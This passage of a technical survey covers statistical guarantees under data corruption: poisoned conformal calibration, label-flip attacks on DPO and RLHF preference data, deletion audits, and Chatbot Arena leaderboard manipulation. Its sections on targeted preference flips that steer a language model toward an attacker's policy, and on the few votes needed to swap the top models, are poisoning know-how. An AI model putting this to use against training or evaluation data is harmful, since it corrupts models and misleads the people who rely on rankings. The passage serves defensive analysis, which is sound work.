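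for every choice of bad records, provided that ε₂ is below α.

A training method has sensitivity L if overwriting any given fraction of the training records changes each prediction by at most L times that fraction. For a linear median regression with inputs of length at most 1 and a penalty of 0.1 on large coefficients, L is 10, so 5% bad training records can change each prediction by at most 0.5 and the interval's length by at most 1. Deep networks may have no useful L, since a few bad records can completely change some of their predictions.

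The number r is the lowest density of clean scores near the threshold. Where scores are sparse, a small change in rank moves the threshold a long way. In the running example with 5% bad calibration records, r is 0.12 and the second term is 0.78. The exact worst case from the table is 0.59, so the bound is fairly close. As ε₂ approaches α, the relevant scores lie farther out in the tail, r falls, and the bound grows rapidly.

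Clarkson and colleagues earlier bounded the change in the average threshold, but their bound grows with the square root of the sample size and with the distance between the clean and bad scores, which an adversary can make arbitrarily large. Zhang and colleagues give a bound that grows with neither. They also prove that, in a simple model where the analyst only predicts a constant plus noise, no way of choosing the prediction can improve on the order of their bound.

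The simulations used 5,000 training and 5,000 calibration records, with extreme outliers as the corruption and a 90% coverage target. The intervals grew steadily longer as the share of bad training records rose. Bad calibration records had a modest effect until their share approached 10%, then a very large one. On four real data sets, less extreme corruption, such as shifted or noisier values, mostly did less damage than the outliers.

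### Reliable prediction sets

A guarantee of average coverage doesn't protect an individual prediction. Scholten and Günnemann address this with *reliable prediction sets*, each with a certified radius. The certificate can rule out that an attacker removed a class from the set, that an attacker added one, or both.

Their method applies the idea of partition voting twice. On the training data it works as before, except that the vote shares now determine each class's score. In this method, a higher score means a better fit. If π₁, π₂ and so on are the vote shares, class y gets the score

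exp(π_y)/(exp(π₁) + exp(π₂) + …)

In their tests, using the vote shares directly made the prediction sets too large. They also split the calibration data into parts and compute a separate threshold from each, which gives several prediction sets for the same input. The final set contains the classes that appear in enough of these sets.

They set this bar with a binomial calculation. With 22 parts and a 90% target, a class must appear in at least 18 of the 22 sets. One altered calibration record can change only one of these sets. A class that appears in all 22 therefore stays in the final set after any four changes, and a class that appears in none can't enter it until at least 18 sets have changed. (Overwriting an image again counts as two changes.)

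Bad training records are harder to deal with because they can change the votes for the new input and for every calibration record at once. The analyst computes the highest and lowest scores each record could have after r vote changes, uses them to find the highest and lowest possible thresholds, and checks whether any class's score could cross them.

Scholten and Günnemann tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images for calibration and 9,000 for testing:

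| Poisoned data | Parts | Coverage on clean data | Average set size | Certified sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 22 | 90.2% | 0.94 | over 93% can't lose a class after 4 changes |
| Training | 100 | 90.7% | 3.18 | over 34% can't lose a class after 4 changes |
| Both | 100 training, 40 calibration | 92% | 3.41 | over 31% can't lose a class after 3 changes to each |

Protecting against calibration attacks barely enlarges the prediction sets, whose average size is below 1 because some are empty. For over 87% of the sets, an attacker who made 15 changes to the calibration data couldn't have added a class. Protecting the training data makes the sets more than three times as large, since each classifier learns from only 1% of the images. About two-thirds of these sets have no certificate against losing a class after four changes to a training set of 50,000 images. Scholten and Günnemann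 acknowledge that the loss of accuracy is worse on larger problems such as CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

The claim that the final sets keep 90% coverage on clean data also relies on a binomial calculation that assumes the 22 sets miss the true class independently. The sets use separate calibration records, but they are all built for the same input, so most of them are likely to miss the true class together when the input is hard to classify. With a very large number of parts of 99 records each, coverage would be only about 87%. It stayed above 90% in the experiments because the parts were small and rounding made each threshold more conservative than necessary.

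One rule that doesn't require independence is to calibrate each set at 95% and keep the classes that appear in more than half of the sets. On average, at most 5% of the sets miss the true class, so the probability that half or more miss it is at most 10%. This makes the sets somewhat larger. The problem doesn't affect the certificates, because they concern changes to a set, not its coverage.

### Random label noise

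Calibration labels are often wrong by accident, for instance when doctors disagree about a scan. Random errors like these are easier to handle than an attack because they usually produce high scores, which make ordinary calibration cover too much rather than too little. An analyst who knows the noise rate can correct for this.

Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, assume that with probability ε a random class replaces the true label. For any threshold, the share of recorded labels inside the sets is then

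(1 − ε) × (share of true labels inside) + ε × (share of random labels inside)

The analyst can measure the share of recorded labels that fall inside the prediction sets. For random labels, this share is the average set size divided by the number of classes. The only remaining unknown is the share for true labels, so the analyst can solve for it and pick the threshold where it reaches 90%.

Suppose there are 100 classes and 20% of the labels have been replaced with classes chosen uniformly at random. If prediction sets with an average of 10 classes contain 74% of the recorded labels, they contain (0.74 − 0.2 × 0.1)/0.8 = 90% of the true ones. Ordinary calibration would require the sets to contain 90% of the recorded labels. Unaltered labels can contribute at most 80 percentage points, so the sets would have to contain at least half of the random labels, which requires an average of at least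 50 classes.

Clarkson and colleagues use a similar correction, which reduced both excess coverage and set size on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with real human labelling errors. Cohen, Goldberger and Tirer developed a counterpart for regression in *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models Under Label Noise* (2025) and tested it on predicting age from chest X-rays. With noisy calibration labels and a 90% target, uncorrected intervals covered 96.1% of cases and were 64% longer than those from clean labels. The corrected intervals covered 90.6% and were 16% longer.

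Such a correction is dangerous if the errors aren't random. In the example with 100 classes, the analyst lowers the threshold because bad labels should mostly fall outside the sets. If an attacker instead supplied the bad 20% and made sure the model predicts them perfectly, the same figures would mean the sets contain only (0.74 − 0.2)/0.8 = 67.5% of the true labels.

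## What error bounds survive when preference data is corrupted?

Developers train chatbots partly on comparisons. A person picks the better of two answers to the same question, and the model learns to produce answers like the ones people pick. An attacker who controls some of these choices can reverse them, but can't create an extreme outlier, such as a false measurement 500 units from the rest of the data. This limits the damage, as long as the attacker can't also change the answers that people compare.

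Most methods for such data assume the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every option a score. The log-odds that people prefer A to B equal A's score minus B's, so

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 2.2 means 90%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in two steps. The developer first fits a reward model, which predicts the score of any answer, and then trains the language model to produce answers with high predicted scores, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the language model directly to the comparisons. It uses β × log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) as the score of answer y to question x, where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to that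 answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

### Two options and many votes

Suppose A wins 55% of a very large number of votes against B, a score difference of 0.20. If an attacker may have altered up to 5% of the votes, the true win rate is between 0.50 and 0.60. The score difference is then between log(0.5/0.5) = 0 and log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so the analyst can't exclude a tie, however many votes there are. With 10,000 votes, sampling error adds another 0.01 to each end of the range for the win rate.

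An attacker who can only add votes, for instance to a public leaderboard, does less damage. If fake votes make up 5% of the total and the observed rate is 0.55, the true rate lies between (0.55 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.526 and 0.55/0.95 = 0.579. This range excludes a tie if there are unlimited votes in total, so that there is no sampling error.

The same 5% corruption distorts the score difference far more when one option nearly always wins. If A wins 95% of the votes and 5% may have been altered, the true win rate lies between 90% and 100%, and the score difference lies between 2.2 and infinity. A small change in a win rate p changes the score difference by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. This factor is 4 at 50%, 11 at 90% and 101 at 99%, and it appears in every bound below.

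### What one flipped label does to DPO

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study a simplified "log-linear" language model. Each answer y to a question x has a fixed vector of d features, ψ(x, y), with norm at most 1. The model gives answer y with probability proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)), and training changes only θ.

Let v be the winner's features minus the loser's. The DPO loss on this pair is −log σ(z), where z = β(θ·v − b) and b is a constant that depends on the starting model. The effect of a flip follows in three steps:

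1. The gradient of the loss is −β(1 − σ(z))v. Training moves θ against the gradient, so the pair pulls θ towards the winner, and the pull is stronger if the model currently favours the loser.
2. A flip reverses the signs of v, b and z. Because 1 − σ(−z) = σ(z), the gradient becomes βσ(z)v.
3. The new gradient minus the old one is βσ(z)v + β(1 − σ(z))v = βv.

The gradient shift caused by a flipped label doesn't depend on θ, so it is the same vector throughout training. Since v has length at most 2, flipping K of N labels shifts the average gradient by at most 2βK/N, or 0.1β if the attacker flips 5% of the labels. In least-squares regression, by contrast, a single false response can shift the gradient by any amount.

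### From the gradient to the parameters

As in regression, a bound on the gradient gives a useful bound on θ only if the loss curves enough. Suppose the clean gradient grows by at least μ for every unit of distance from the clean optimum. Where training on the attacked data stops, the attacked gradient is zero, so the clean gradient is no larger than the shift. The two optima are therefore at most

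shift/μ

apart. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this bound that holds after any number of training steps.

In log-linear DPO, each pair adds curvature β²σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) × ‖v‖² along its own v. The factor σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is again p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability that the winner is better. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. With a single pair of options, a shift of 0.05 at a win rate of 55% gives an error of 0.05/0.2475 = 0.20, which matches the earlier win-rate example. At a win rate of 99%, the same shift gives an error of about 5.

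As preferences approach certainty, the curvature approaches zero and the bound grows without limit. Yang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that θ stays within a distance R of its starting value, which keeps the curvature positive, though it may be tiny. With β = 1 and R = 5, z can reach 10, where the factor is about 0.00005.

Having more features weakens the bound further, because μ is the curvature in the flattest direction. Even if every pair had the maximum factor of 0.25, the bound would be at least 2εd/β. In the paper's main experiment, with 384 features, β = 1 and 30% of labels flipped, this minimum is 230, but a targeted attack moved the parameters of ordinary DPO by only about 31.

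### Removing the pairs that could do most harm

An analyst could use the constant shift to defend against flips. The length of βv indicates how much harm flipping that pair could do, and a flip only reverses the sign of βv, so the analyst can compute the length without knowing which answer really won. Trim-K DPO removes the K pairs with the largest lengths, flipped or not, and trains on the rest. K must be at least the number of flips.

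The bound for Trim-K covers both the flips that survive and the clean information that trimming discards. If s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … are the sorted lengths, the gradient is off by at most

K·s₍K+1₎/(N − K) + (K·s₍K+1₎ + s₁ + … + s₍K₎)/N

Without trimming, K flips can shift the gradient by at most (s₁ + … + s₍K₎)/N, which is already part of this expression. The computable guarantee for Trim-K is therefore never better than the one for ordinary DPO. A tighter version exists, but it depends on the clean labels, which the analyst doesn't have. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't rank the methods.

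So the case for trimming is experimental. They flipped 30% of the labels in 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences data set and measured how far each trained policy was from the one that DPO learns from clean data. The table gives this distance as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so lower is better:

| Method | Random flips | Flips of the K longest pairs | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
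| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with a penalty on moving θ | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with the same penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| DPO corrected for random noise | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trimming works very well when the attacker flips exactly the pairs that trimming removes. The targeted attack instead chooses flips that steer the model towards the attacker's chosen policy. Against this attack, trimming alone did worse than no defence because it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs. The penalty helped against the targeted attack by adding curvature, but it also moves the policy by 0.069 when the data are clean. The correction for random noise was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones. Corrections for random label noise in conformal prediction have the same weakness.

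If K is too small, the guarantee fails, and if it is too large, trimming discards clean data. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, Trim-K without the penalty mostly did worse as K rose, even as K approached the true number of flips. When the researchers chose K by comparing results against the clean policy, which a real analyst wouldn't have, their choice was below the true number in 21 of 36 cases. A K that performs well therefore shouldn't be treated as an estimate of how many labels are corrupted.

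The guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, whose loss has no guaranteed curvature. The shift that a flip causes also changes as the network trains.

### One error term for each vote

Another approach adds an unknown error to each comparison. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) models the log-odds of the i-th vote as the score difference plus δᵢ, where δᵢ is zero for all but s of the n votes. Its method, R³M, estimates the scores and the errors together, with a penalty λ on the total size of the errors so that most are estimated as zero.

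For a finite number of questions and answers, they prove that the average squared error of the estimated score differences is at most a constant times

s/n + (number of question–answer pairs)/n

If a fixed fraction ε of the votes is bad, the first term is ε, so the typical error is of order √ε and doesn't vanish with more data. The error vanishes only if the number of bad votes grows more slowly than the data set.

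This result gives less support to R³M than it seems to. The theorem sets λ to 1/n, so raising δᵢ by a small amount increases the penalty by 1/n times that amount and the average log-likelihood by less. Every estimated error is therefore exactly zero, and the method reduces to ordinary maximum likelihood with a limit on the size of the scores. The theorem thus shows that ordinary maximum likelihood tolerates a small number of bounded errors, which fits with the limited effect of a flip in DPO.

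The theorem also requires the errors to be bounded, and its constant grows exponentially with the bound. Suppose the true score difference is 2, so people pick the right answer 88% of the time, and an attacker makes the vote wrong 99% of the time. This requires an error of −6.6, which makes the constant over 100 million. Making the vote wrong every time would require an infinite error, which the assumption rules out.

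Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, correct a mistake in the likelihood used for R³M, in which the probabilities of the two possible votes don't sum to 1. They also extend the guarantee from the scores to the policy that the model learns. For N comparisons, its shortfall from the best policy is at most of order

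(G² + 1)(3 + e^R) × √((total size of the errors + a complexity term)/N)

where R is the range of the rewards and G measures how well the data cover the answers that matter. With a fixed fraction of bad votes, this is again of order √ε. The factor 3 + e^R is 151 when rewards range from 0 to 5. The analyst also has to know the total size of the errors, because the theorem uses it to set one of the method's parameters. And the range of λ in this theorem again forces every estimated error to zero.

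Both groups' experiments used smaller values of λ, where the error terms do have an effect. Bukharin and colleagues tested R³M on simulated robots and on Llama-2 7B, an open language model. Adding it to DPO raised the win rate over the starting model from 60% to 64% in dialogue and from 58% to 62% in summarisation, as judged by another language model. It estimated non-zero errors for 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summarisation ones. Those shares depend on λ, so they don't measure how much of the data is bad.

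The robot experiments included a harsher test, which flipped the comparisons with the clearest winners. When about 6% of the labels were wrong, a simulated running robot earned 94% of the achievable reward with ordinary training and 90% with R³M. At 25%, the robot earned 9% and 21%, respectively, so R³M helped, but the robot still largely failed to learn the task. Chen and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a public preference data set without adding corruption. With their method, the model won 7.6% of comparisons against a version of GPT-4, compared with 6.3% with ordinary DPO.

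### Why data coverage governs the bound

As with calibration by group, an attacker can concentrate the bad records where data are scarce. If only 2% of the votes compare A with C, an attacker who controls 1% of all votes can corrupt half of those comparisons, and C's score could then be almost anything. In general, the fraction that matters is ε/q, where ε is the share of all data the attacker controls and q is the share relevant to the question.

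Data coverage generalises q to options with many features. A comparison informs us only about the direction in which the two options' features differ. The data have *uniform coverage* if these differences vary by at least a fixed amount ξ in every direction, so no direction depends on only a few records.

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove bounds for several kinds of coverage. In their setting, a decision-maker acts over H steps, rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, and people compare whole sequences of actions. They call their corruption model Huber contamination, but it is replacement contamination. The attacker may rewrite the actions as well as the votes.

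Under uniform coverage, their method first filters out records with suspicious features. It then looks for the rewards that best fit some subset of 1 − ε of the records, alternating between choosing the subset and fitting the rewards. Finally, it passes the rewards to an existing robust algorithm that finds a policy. With enough data, the policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible by an amount proportional to

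(1/ξ) × ε × exp(√log(1/ε))

The term ε × exp(√log(1/ε)) is nearly linear in ε, but only when ε is very small. At 1% corruption, it is 0.086, hardly better than √ε = 0.1. At 0.01% corruption, it is 0.002, compared with √ε = 0.01.

The theorem also requires ξ to be at least 5ε, since otherwise the attacker could dominate some direction. This restriction is severe when the number of features, d, is large. If the feature vectors have length at most 1, ξ can't exceed 4/d, so the guarantee covers at most 0.8% corruption with 100 features and 0.02% with 4,000.

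The weaker kinds of coverage require good data only about what the target policy does. The data may then not determine all the parameters, so the method keeps every set of rewards that fits the data almost as well as the best one, and looks for a policy that does well under the least favourable of them. Corrupted records can change the average log-likelihood by order ε. Near the best fit, the log-likelihood falls in proportion to the square of the error in the predicted score differences, so errors of order √ε remain plausible. The coverage constant limits how much larger these errors can be for the target policy than for the data.

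The first of these guarantees is only of order ε^(1/4), or 0.32 at 1% corruption. It is this weak because the algorithm has access only to approximate policy values, and estimating from them the direction in which to change the rewards magnifies the errors. Mandal and colleagues restore the rate √ε with a new algorithm that computes this direction directly, under a different coverage condition that is neither stronger nor weaker than the first. These upper bounds do not rule out a better method.

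The constants make these bounds of little use in practice. The ε^(1/4) result needs on the order of d⁵/ε³ comparisons, which is 10¹¹ for ten features (d = 10) and 1% corruption (ε = 0.01). The √ε bound scales as H²d^(3/2)√ε, while the total reward is at most H√d. For a single step (H = 1) and 100 features, ignoring other constants, the bound is smaller than the largest possible reward only when ε is below 0.01%.

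The set of plausible rewards has the same problem. It includes every reward whose average log-likelihood is within about 6εH√d of the best fit's, a margin of 0.6 for one step, 100 features and 1% corruption. If all answers are equally good, each vote has a probability of 50% and the average log-likelihood is −0.69. The set therefore includes this possibility unless the best fit gives the recorded votes an average probability of more than about 91%.

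### Several agents

The data must cover more when there are several decision-makers. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) study n agents that affect one another's rewards, with a separate preference label for each agent on every comparison. They aim for a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour, and measure error as the total the agents could still gain by such changes.

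The weaker condition, *unilateral coverage*, requires data on the equilibrium and on every deviation from it by a single agent, because the analyst has to know what each agent would earn by deviating. The error is then of order n√ε, while under uniform coverage it is nearly linear in ε. The methods that achieve these two bounds are computationally infeasible. Nika and colleagues give a faster method whose error is still of order √ε. It applies to a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which agents follow a shared random plan and none would gain by opting out in advance.

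### Learning while the votes arrive

If the learner can choose what people compare, it doesn't have to rely on the coverage of an existing data set. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a learner that carries out a sequence of actions in each of T rounds, after which a person votes for either that sequence or a fixed reference sequence. The attacker sees each true vote and may flip up to C votes in total. To improve the worst outcomes, the method judges a policy by its average reward in the worst share ρ of cases.

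A flipped vote does the most harm in a direction where the learner has little data. The method therefore gives comparisons in such directions less weight, and sets the weight before the vote arrives. This caps the influence of any flip at a chosen value χ. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of plausible reward parameters, whose radius is the sum of a small fixed term, a sampling term and χC, where C is the number of flips. The recommended χ is inversely proportional to C, so χC stays constant as C rises. But the weights still shrink, so the same votes count for less and the ellipsoid gets wider.

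When the learner knows how its actions affect the environment, its regret, meaning its total shortfall from the best policy over all rounds, is of order

(d/κ)√(T/ρ) + dC/(κρ)

apart from logarithmic factors and lower-order terms. Here κ is the smallest slope of σ over the possible score differences, so it is at most 0.09 if some win rates reach 90% and at most 0.0099 if some reach 99%. Dividing by T shows that flips cost at most order dε/(κρ) per round, with ε = C/T. This is linear in ε without any coverage assumption, because the learner collects votes on the behaviour it is actually considering. If it cares only about the worst 5% of outcomes, the bound on the cost of each flip is 20 times as large as for the average outcome. The learner must know an upper limit on C.

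Ni and Lai tested this in a small simulation with two reward parameters, 6,000 rounds and ten trials. Ellipsoids that ignored corruption excluded the true parameters at some point in two of the ten trials with 60 flipped votes, and in all ten with 80 (1.3% of the votes). The corrected ellipsoids contained the true parameters throughout every trial. Weighting the comparisons roughly halved the regret compared with a method that only enlarged the radius. The uncorrected method sometimes had the lowest regret, so low regret is not evidence that the stated uncertainty is right.

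### Bounds for a deployed model

In the table, ε is the fraction of bad votes or records, and the orders omit sampling error and constants:

| Source | What the bound limits | Order in ε | What the analyst must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Change in the parameters | ε/μ | Limit on the number of flips |
| Mandal and colleagues | Lost reward | Nearly ε, √ε or ε^(1/4), depending on coverage | ε |
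| Nika and colleagues | Gain from deviating | Nearly ε or √ε, depending on coverage | ε |
| Bukharin and colleagues | Error in score differences | √ε | Number and maximum size of the errors, to compute the bound |
| Chen and colleagues | Lost reward, with penalties for long answers and for leaving the starting model | √ε | Total size of the errors |
| Ni and Lai | Lost reward per round | ε/(κρ) | Limit on the number of flips |

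None of these six papers gives an interval that a developer could attach to a deployed language model. Most of the proofs cover linear models or finite lists of options. Chen and colleagues' bound allows more general policies, but it contains a coverage constant that nobody can compute without knowing the true rewards. Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a grid world and leave language models to future work. Only Ni and Lai also checked the coverage of their confidence set, an ellipsoid, in experiments, and that check involved two parameters.

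A developer can get a usable interval for a narrower quantity, the rate at which people prefer the finished model's answers to a baseline's. This requires fresh votes but no assumption about how the model was trained. Suppose the model wins 65% of 2,000 such votes, and an attacker may have altered up to 5% of them. Adding 5 percentage points for corruption to the ordinary sampling error gives a 95% interval from about 58% to 72%, so the model beats the baseline on the kind of questions the voters saw. The calculation treats the votes as independent, which is wrong if a few annotators cast many of them.

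## How many corrupted records would overturn a conclusion?

The chatbot in the last example won 1,300 of 2,000 votes and lost 700. An analyst can calculate how many votes an attacker would have to alter to create that lead, instead of assuming that at most 5% were altered. Turning a loss into a win changes the gap between wins and losses by 2, so an attacker would have to alter 300 votes to make a tie look like this result, or add 600 forged wins. A reader who finds that implausible can accept the result without first setting a limit on the fraction of corrupted votes.

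For a simple comparison, we can find this number by counting. Other conclusions depend on the data in more complicated ways, and counting also ignores sampling error.

### Auditing by deletion

For a regression coefficient, the analyst can look for the smallest set of records whose removal reverses the conclusion. If an attacker can only add records, deleting the bad ones recovers the clean data. So if no deletion of up to k records changes the sign of the coefficient, an attacker who added up to k records can't have changed it either. An attacker who overwrites records destroys their original contents, so deletion doesn't recover the clean data.

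Trying every possible set takes far too long. There are over a billion ways to remove 4 records from 400, which would take 33 years at one second each. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, use an approximation instead:

1. Fit the model once, giving every record a weight of 1.
2. Compute how fast the estimate changes with each record's weight. This is the record's influence score.
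3. Predict the effect of deleting a set of records by adding up their scores. The most damaging set then consists of the records with the largest scores in the relevant direction.
4. Delete those records and refit the model to check the prediction.

If the refitted model reverses the conclusion, the analyst has proved that this many deletions are enough.

Broderick and colleagues applied this to a trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on business profit was −$4.55 per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. Deleting one household changed the estimate to +$0.40. This change of sign isn't very alarming because the original estimate was already compatible with zero, but deleting 15 households produced a statistically significant estimate of +$7.03, with a standard error of 2.55.

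A larger sample doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a million normal values have an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. The average is 20 standard errors from zero, yet deleting about the highest 0.7% of the values makes it negative. A larger sample shrinks the standard error but not the effect of deleting a fixed share of the data. Broderick and colleagues show that this sensitivity depends on the size of the estimate relative to the noise in the data, even when the model is exactly right and there are no gross outliers.

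### When the search misses a damaging set

Influence scores can fail to identify the point that most affects a fit. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, generated 1,000 points around a line with slope −1 and added a single point a million units away in both x and y. That point pulled the fitted slope to nearly +1, but its influence score was close to zero because the score is proportional to a point's distance from the fitted line, which passed almost exactly through the added point. The method therefore deleted an ordinary point instead of the outlier.

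A small group of outliers can be missed in a similar way. In another test, 10 points out of 1,010 changed the slope from −0.99 to 0.52. Deleting any one of them has little effect because the other nine still pull the fitted line toward them, so adding up the individual effects understates the effect of deleting all ten. This is true even when each individual effect is computed exactly.

A greedy search, which deletes the most influential record, refits the model and repeats, found the damaging set in all of the tests. However, the tests used data that could arise naturally, and an attacker could construct data that defeat the greedy search too.

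Showing that a conclusion is safe therefore requires a proof that no small damaging set exists, not just a failed search for one. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) uses exact optimisation to look for such sets or rule them out, but ruling them out remains difficult for regressions with three or more dimensions. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2024) gives an efficient algorithm that certifies how many deletions a regression withstands. The algorithm produced the first useful certificates for data with four or more dimensions, including economic data sets with hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of records.

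### Two votes at the top of a leaderboard

On the public website Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks the models by their Bradley–Terry scores. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched 57,477 of these votes and found that deleting two of them reverses the order of the top two models. In the two deleted votes, one of the top two models had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

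Upsets like these matter most because, as in DPO, an unexpected vote changes the scores more than an expected one. If a model is expected to win 95% of the time, a loss lowers its score about 19 times as much as a win raises it.

Other leaderboards were less fragile. Swapping the top two models on Search Arena, which compares models that search the web, required deleting 61 of 24,469 votes. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, it required deleting 92 of 3,355, or 2.7%. Refitting without the deleted votes confirmed each of these swaps, but deleting fewer votes may be enough.

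Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, consider added and reversed votes as well as deleted ones. On the same Chatbot Arena data, they could change the leader by reversing three votes, adding nine or deleting five. The earlier search needed only two deletions. The studies may treat ties differently, and in any case a search of this kind gives only an upper limit on the smallest number of votes needed.

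These numbers are tiny partly because the leading models were so close. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required that two neighbouring models' confidence intervals not overlap after the models swapped places, they needed about 13 times as many changes on average. Readers can infer little about how secure the gap is between a strong model and a weak one from how easily two nearly equal models swap places.

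### Testing by betting

Deletion audits examine a data set at one moment, but people read a leaderboard while votes are still arriving. An attacker can wait until a comparison is close and then attack. Even without an attacker, if an analyst recomputes an ordinary 95% interval after every batch of votes, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value exceeds 5%.

Testing by betting avoids this problem. A hypothetical gambler starts with 1 unit of money and, on each vote, bets at even odds that model A will beat model B. With a bet size of 0.2, a win for A multiplies the money by 1.1, a loss multiplies it by 0.9, and a tie leaves it unchanged.

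If A is no better than B, the gambler can't expect to make a profit under any stopping rule. A gambler who stops on reaching 20 units has an expected wealth of at most 1, so the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20 (Ville's inequality). Reaching 20 is therefore evidence at the 5% level that A is better, however often the analyst checks.

The same idea gives intervals for a mean if the analyst runs a separate game against each possible value and keeps the values against which the gambler hasn't yet reached 20. The result is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value simultaneously with probability 95%.

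Forged votes break these guarantees. Starting from 1 unit, 32 forged wins in a row bring the gambler's wealth to 21.

### Why a limit on each record is not enough

A confidence sequence can allow for corruption if the analyst knows an upper limit on ε. In *Huber-robust confidence sequences*, Wang and Ramdas (2023) construct one for the mean under Huber contamination, assuming a known limit on one of the data's moments. Its width has the same optimal order as that of an interval computed once from a fixed sample, and it has smaller constants than some of these intervals, such as those based on the trimmed mean.

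Huber contamination limits the probability that each new record is corrupted. An attacker who waits and then casts 100 forged votes in a row violates that limit, even if those votes are a tiny share of the total. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) proves that raising the limit doesn't help. A vote forged for model A is always a win for A, while an honest vote between equally good models A and B is a win for A half the time, so the total-variation distance between the two is 0.5. A contamination model that permits forged wins must therefore let each vote's distribution move by at least 0.5. That also permits any sequence of wins and losses when A is no better than B, so no test can establish that A is better.

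A limit on the overall fraction of corrupted votes doesn't protect people who read the results before all the votes are in. If 5% of a million votes are corrupted, those could be the first 50,000.

No useful interval can be valid at all times without a known limit on corruption, according to a 2024 result by Agrawal and colleagues that Khosravi and Huo cite. Adaptive intervals for a fixed sample are consistent with this result because they also need a limit.

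### Corruption tolerance

Khosravi and Huo solve this by putting the unknown amount of corruption into the published statement. After each vote, the platform reports that A is better than B unless an attacker corrupted more than a certain number of the votes so far, called the corruption tolerance. With probability at least 95%, every such statement the platform ever publishes about the pair is true. The guarantee holds for any number of corrupted votes, even if the attacker sees every published tolerance.

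The method works because a fixed bet size limits how much one vote can increase the gambler's wealth. With a bet of 0.2, a forged win multiplies the wealth by 1.1, which raises its logarithm by 0.0953. Changing a loss into a win replaces a factor of 0.9 with 1.1, which multiplies the wealth by 1.1/0.9 ≈ 1.22 and raises its logarithm by 0.2007. For a bet of λ, the increase is log(1 + λ/2) for a forged vote and log((2 + λ)/(2 − λ)) for an altered one.

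At error level α, the tolerance is

(log(wealth) − log(1/α))/cost

rounded down. If the result is negative, the platform makes no claim. Otherwise, the tolerance is the number of corrupted votes that the evidence could absorb and still reach the usual threshold.

For forged votes, the proof compares the real gambler with an imaginary one:

1. The imaginary gambler makes the same bets but sits out every forged vote. If A is no better than B, this gambler ever reaches 20 units with probability at most 5%.
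2. Each forged vote multiplies the real gambler's wealth by at most 1.1. After N forged votes, the real gambler therefore has at most 1.1ᴺ times as much as the imaginary one.
3. If the published tolerance is N or more, the real wealth divided by 1.1ᴺ is at least 20. The imaginary gambler must then have at least 20 units too.

When A is no better than B, a published statement is false only if the tolerance is at least N, so the probability of a false statement is at most 5%. The proof does not depend on the size of N or the timing of the forged votes, so it needs no cap on N and covers sudden bursts.

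It doesn't cover an attacker who sees genuine votes before deciding which to change. Such an attacker would alter only losses, so the imaginary gambler would sit out only losses and could profit even if A were no better. For altered votes, the imaginary gambler therefore bets on the original values, and the analyst deducts the larger amount, 0.2007. With a constant bet, the guarantee then holds even against an attacker who knows all future votes.

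The higher penalty is necessary. In simulations with evenly matched models, Khosravi and Huo changed the first 20 losses into wins. A certificate that applied only the penalty for forgery was false in 37% of runs, and in 95% of runs with 40 changes. The certificate with the higher penalty stayed within the 5% error limit.

### A worked example

Suppose A wins 60% of 5,000 votes against B, with no ties. With a bet of 0.2 and α = 0.05, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth is

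3,000 × log(1.1) + 2,000 × log(0.9) = 75.21

Subtracting log(20) = 3.00 leaves 72.21. Dividing by 0.0953 gives a tolerance of 757 forged votes, and dividing by 0.2007 gives 359 altered votes.

A has 1,000 more wins than losses, so 1,000 forged votes or 500 altered ones would be enough to make a tie look like this result. The tolerances are lower because they also allow for sampling error and for constant checking. They also depend on the bet:

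| Bet | Votes until the first claim, at a steady 60% | Forged votes tolerated after 5,000 | Altered votes tolerated after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 160 | 408 | 178 |
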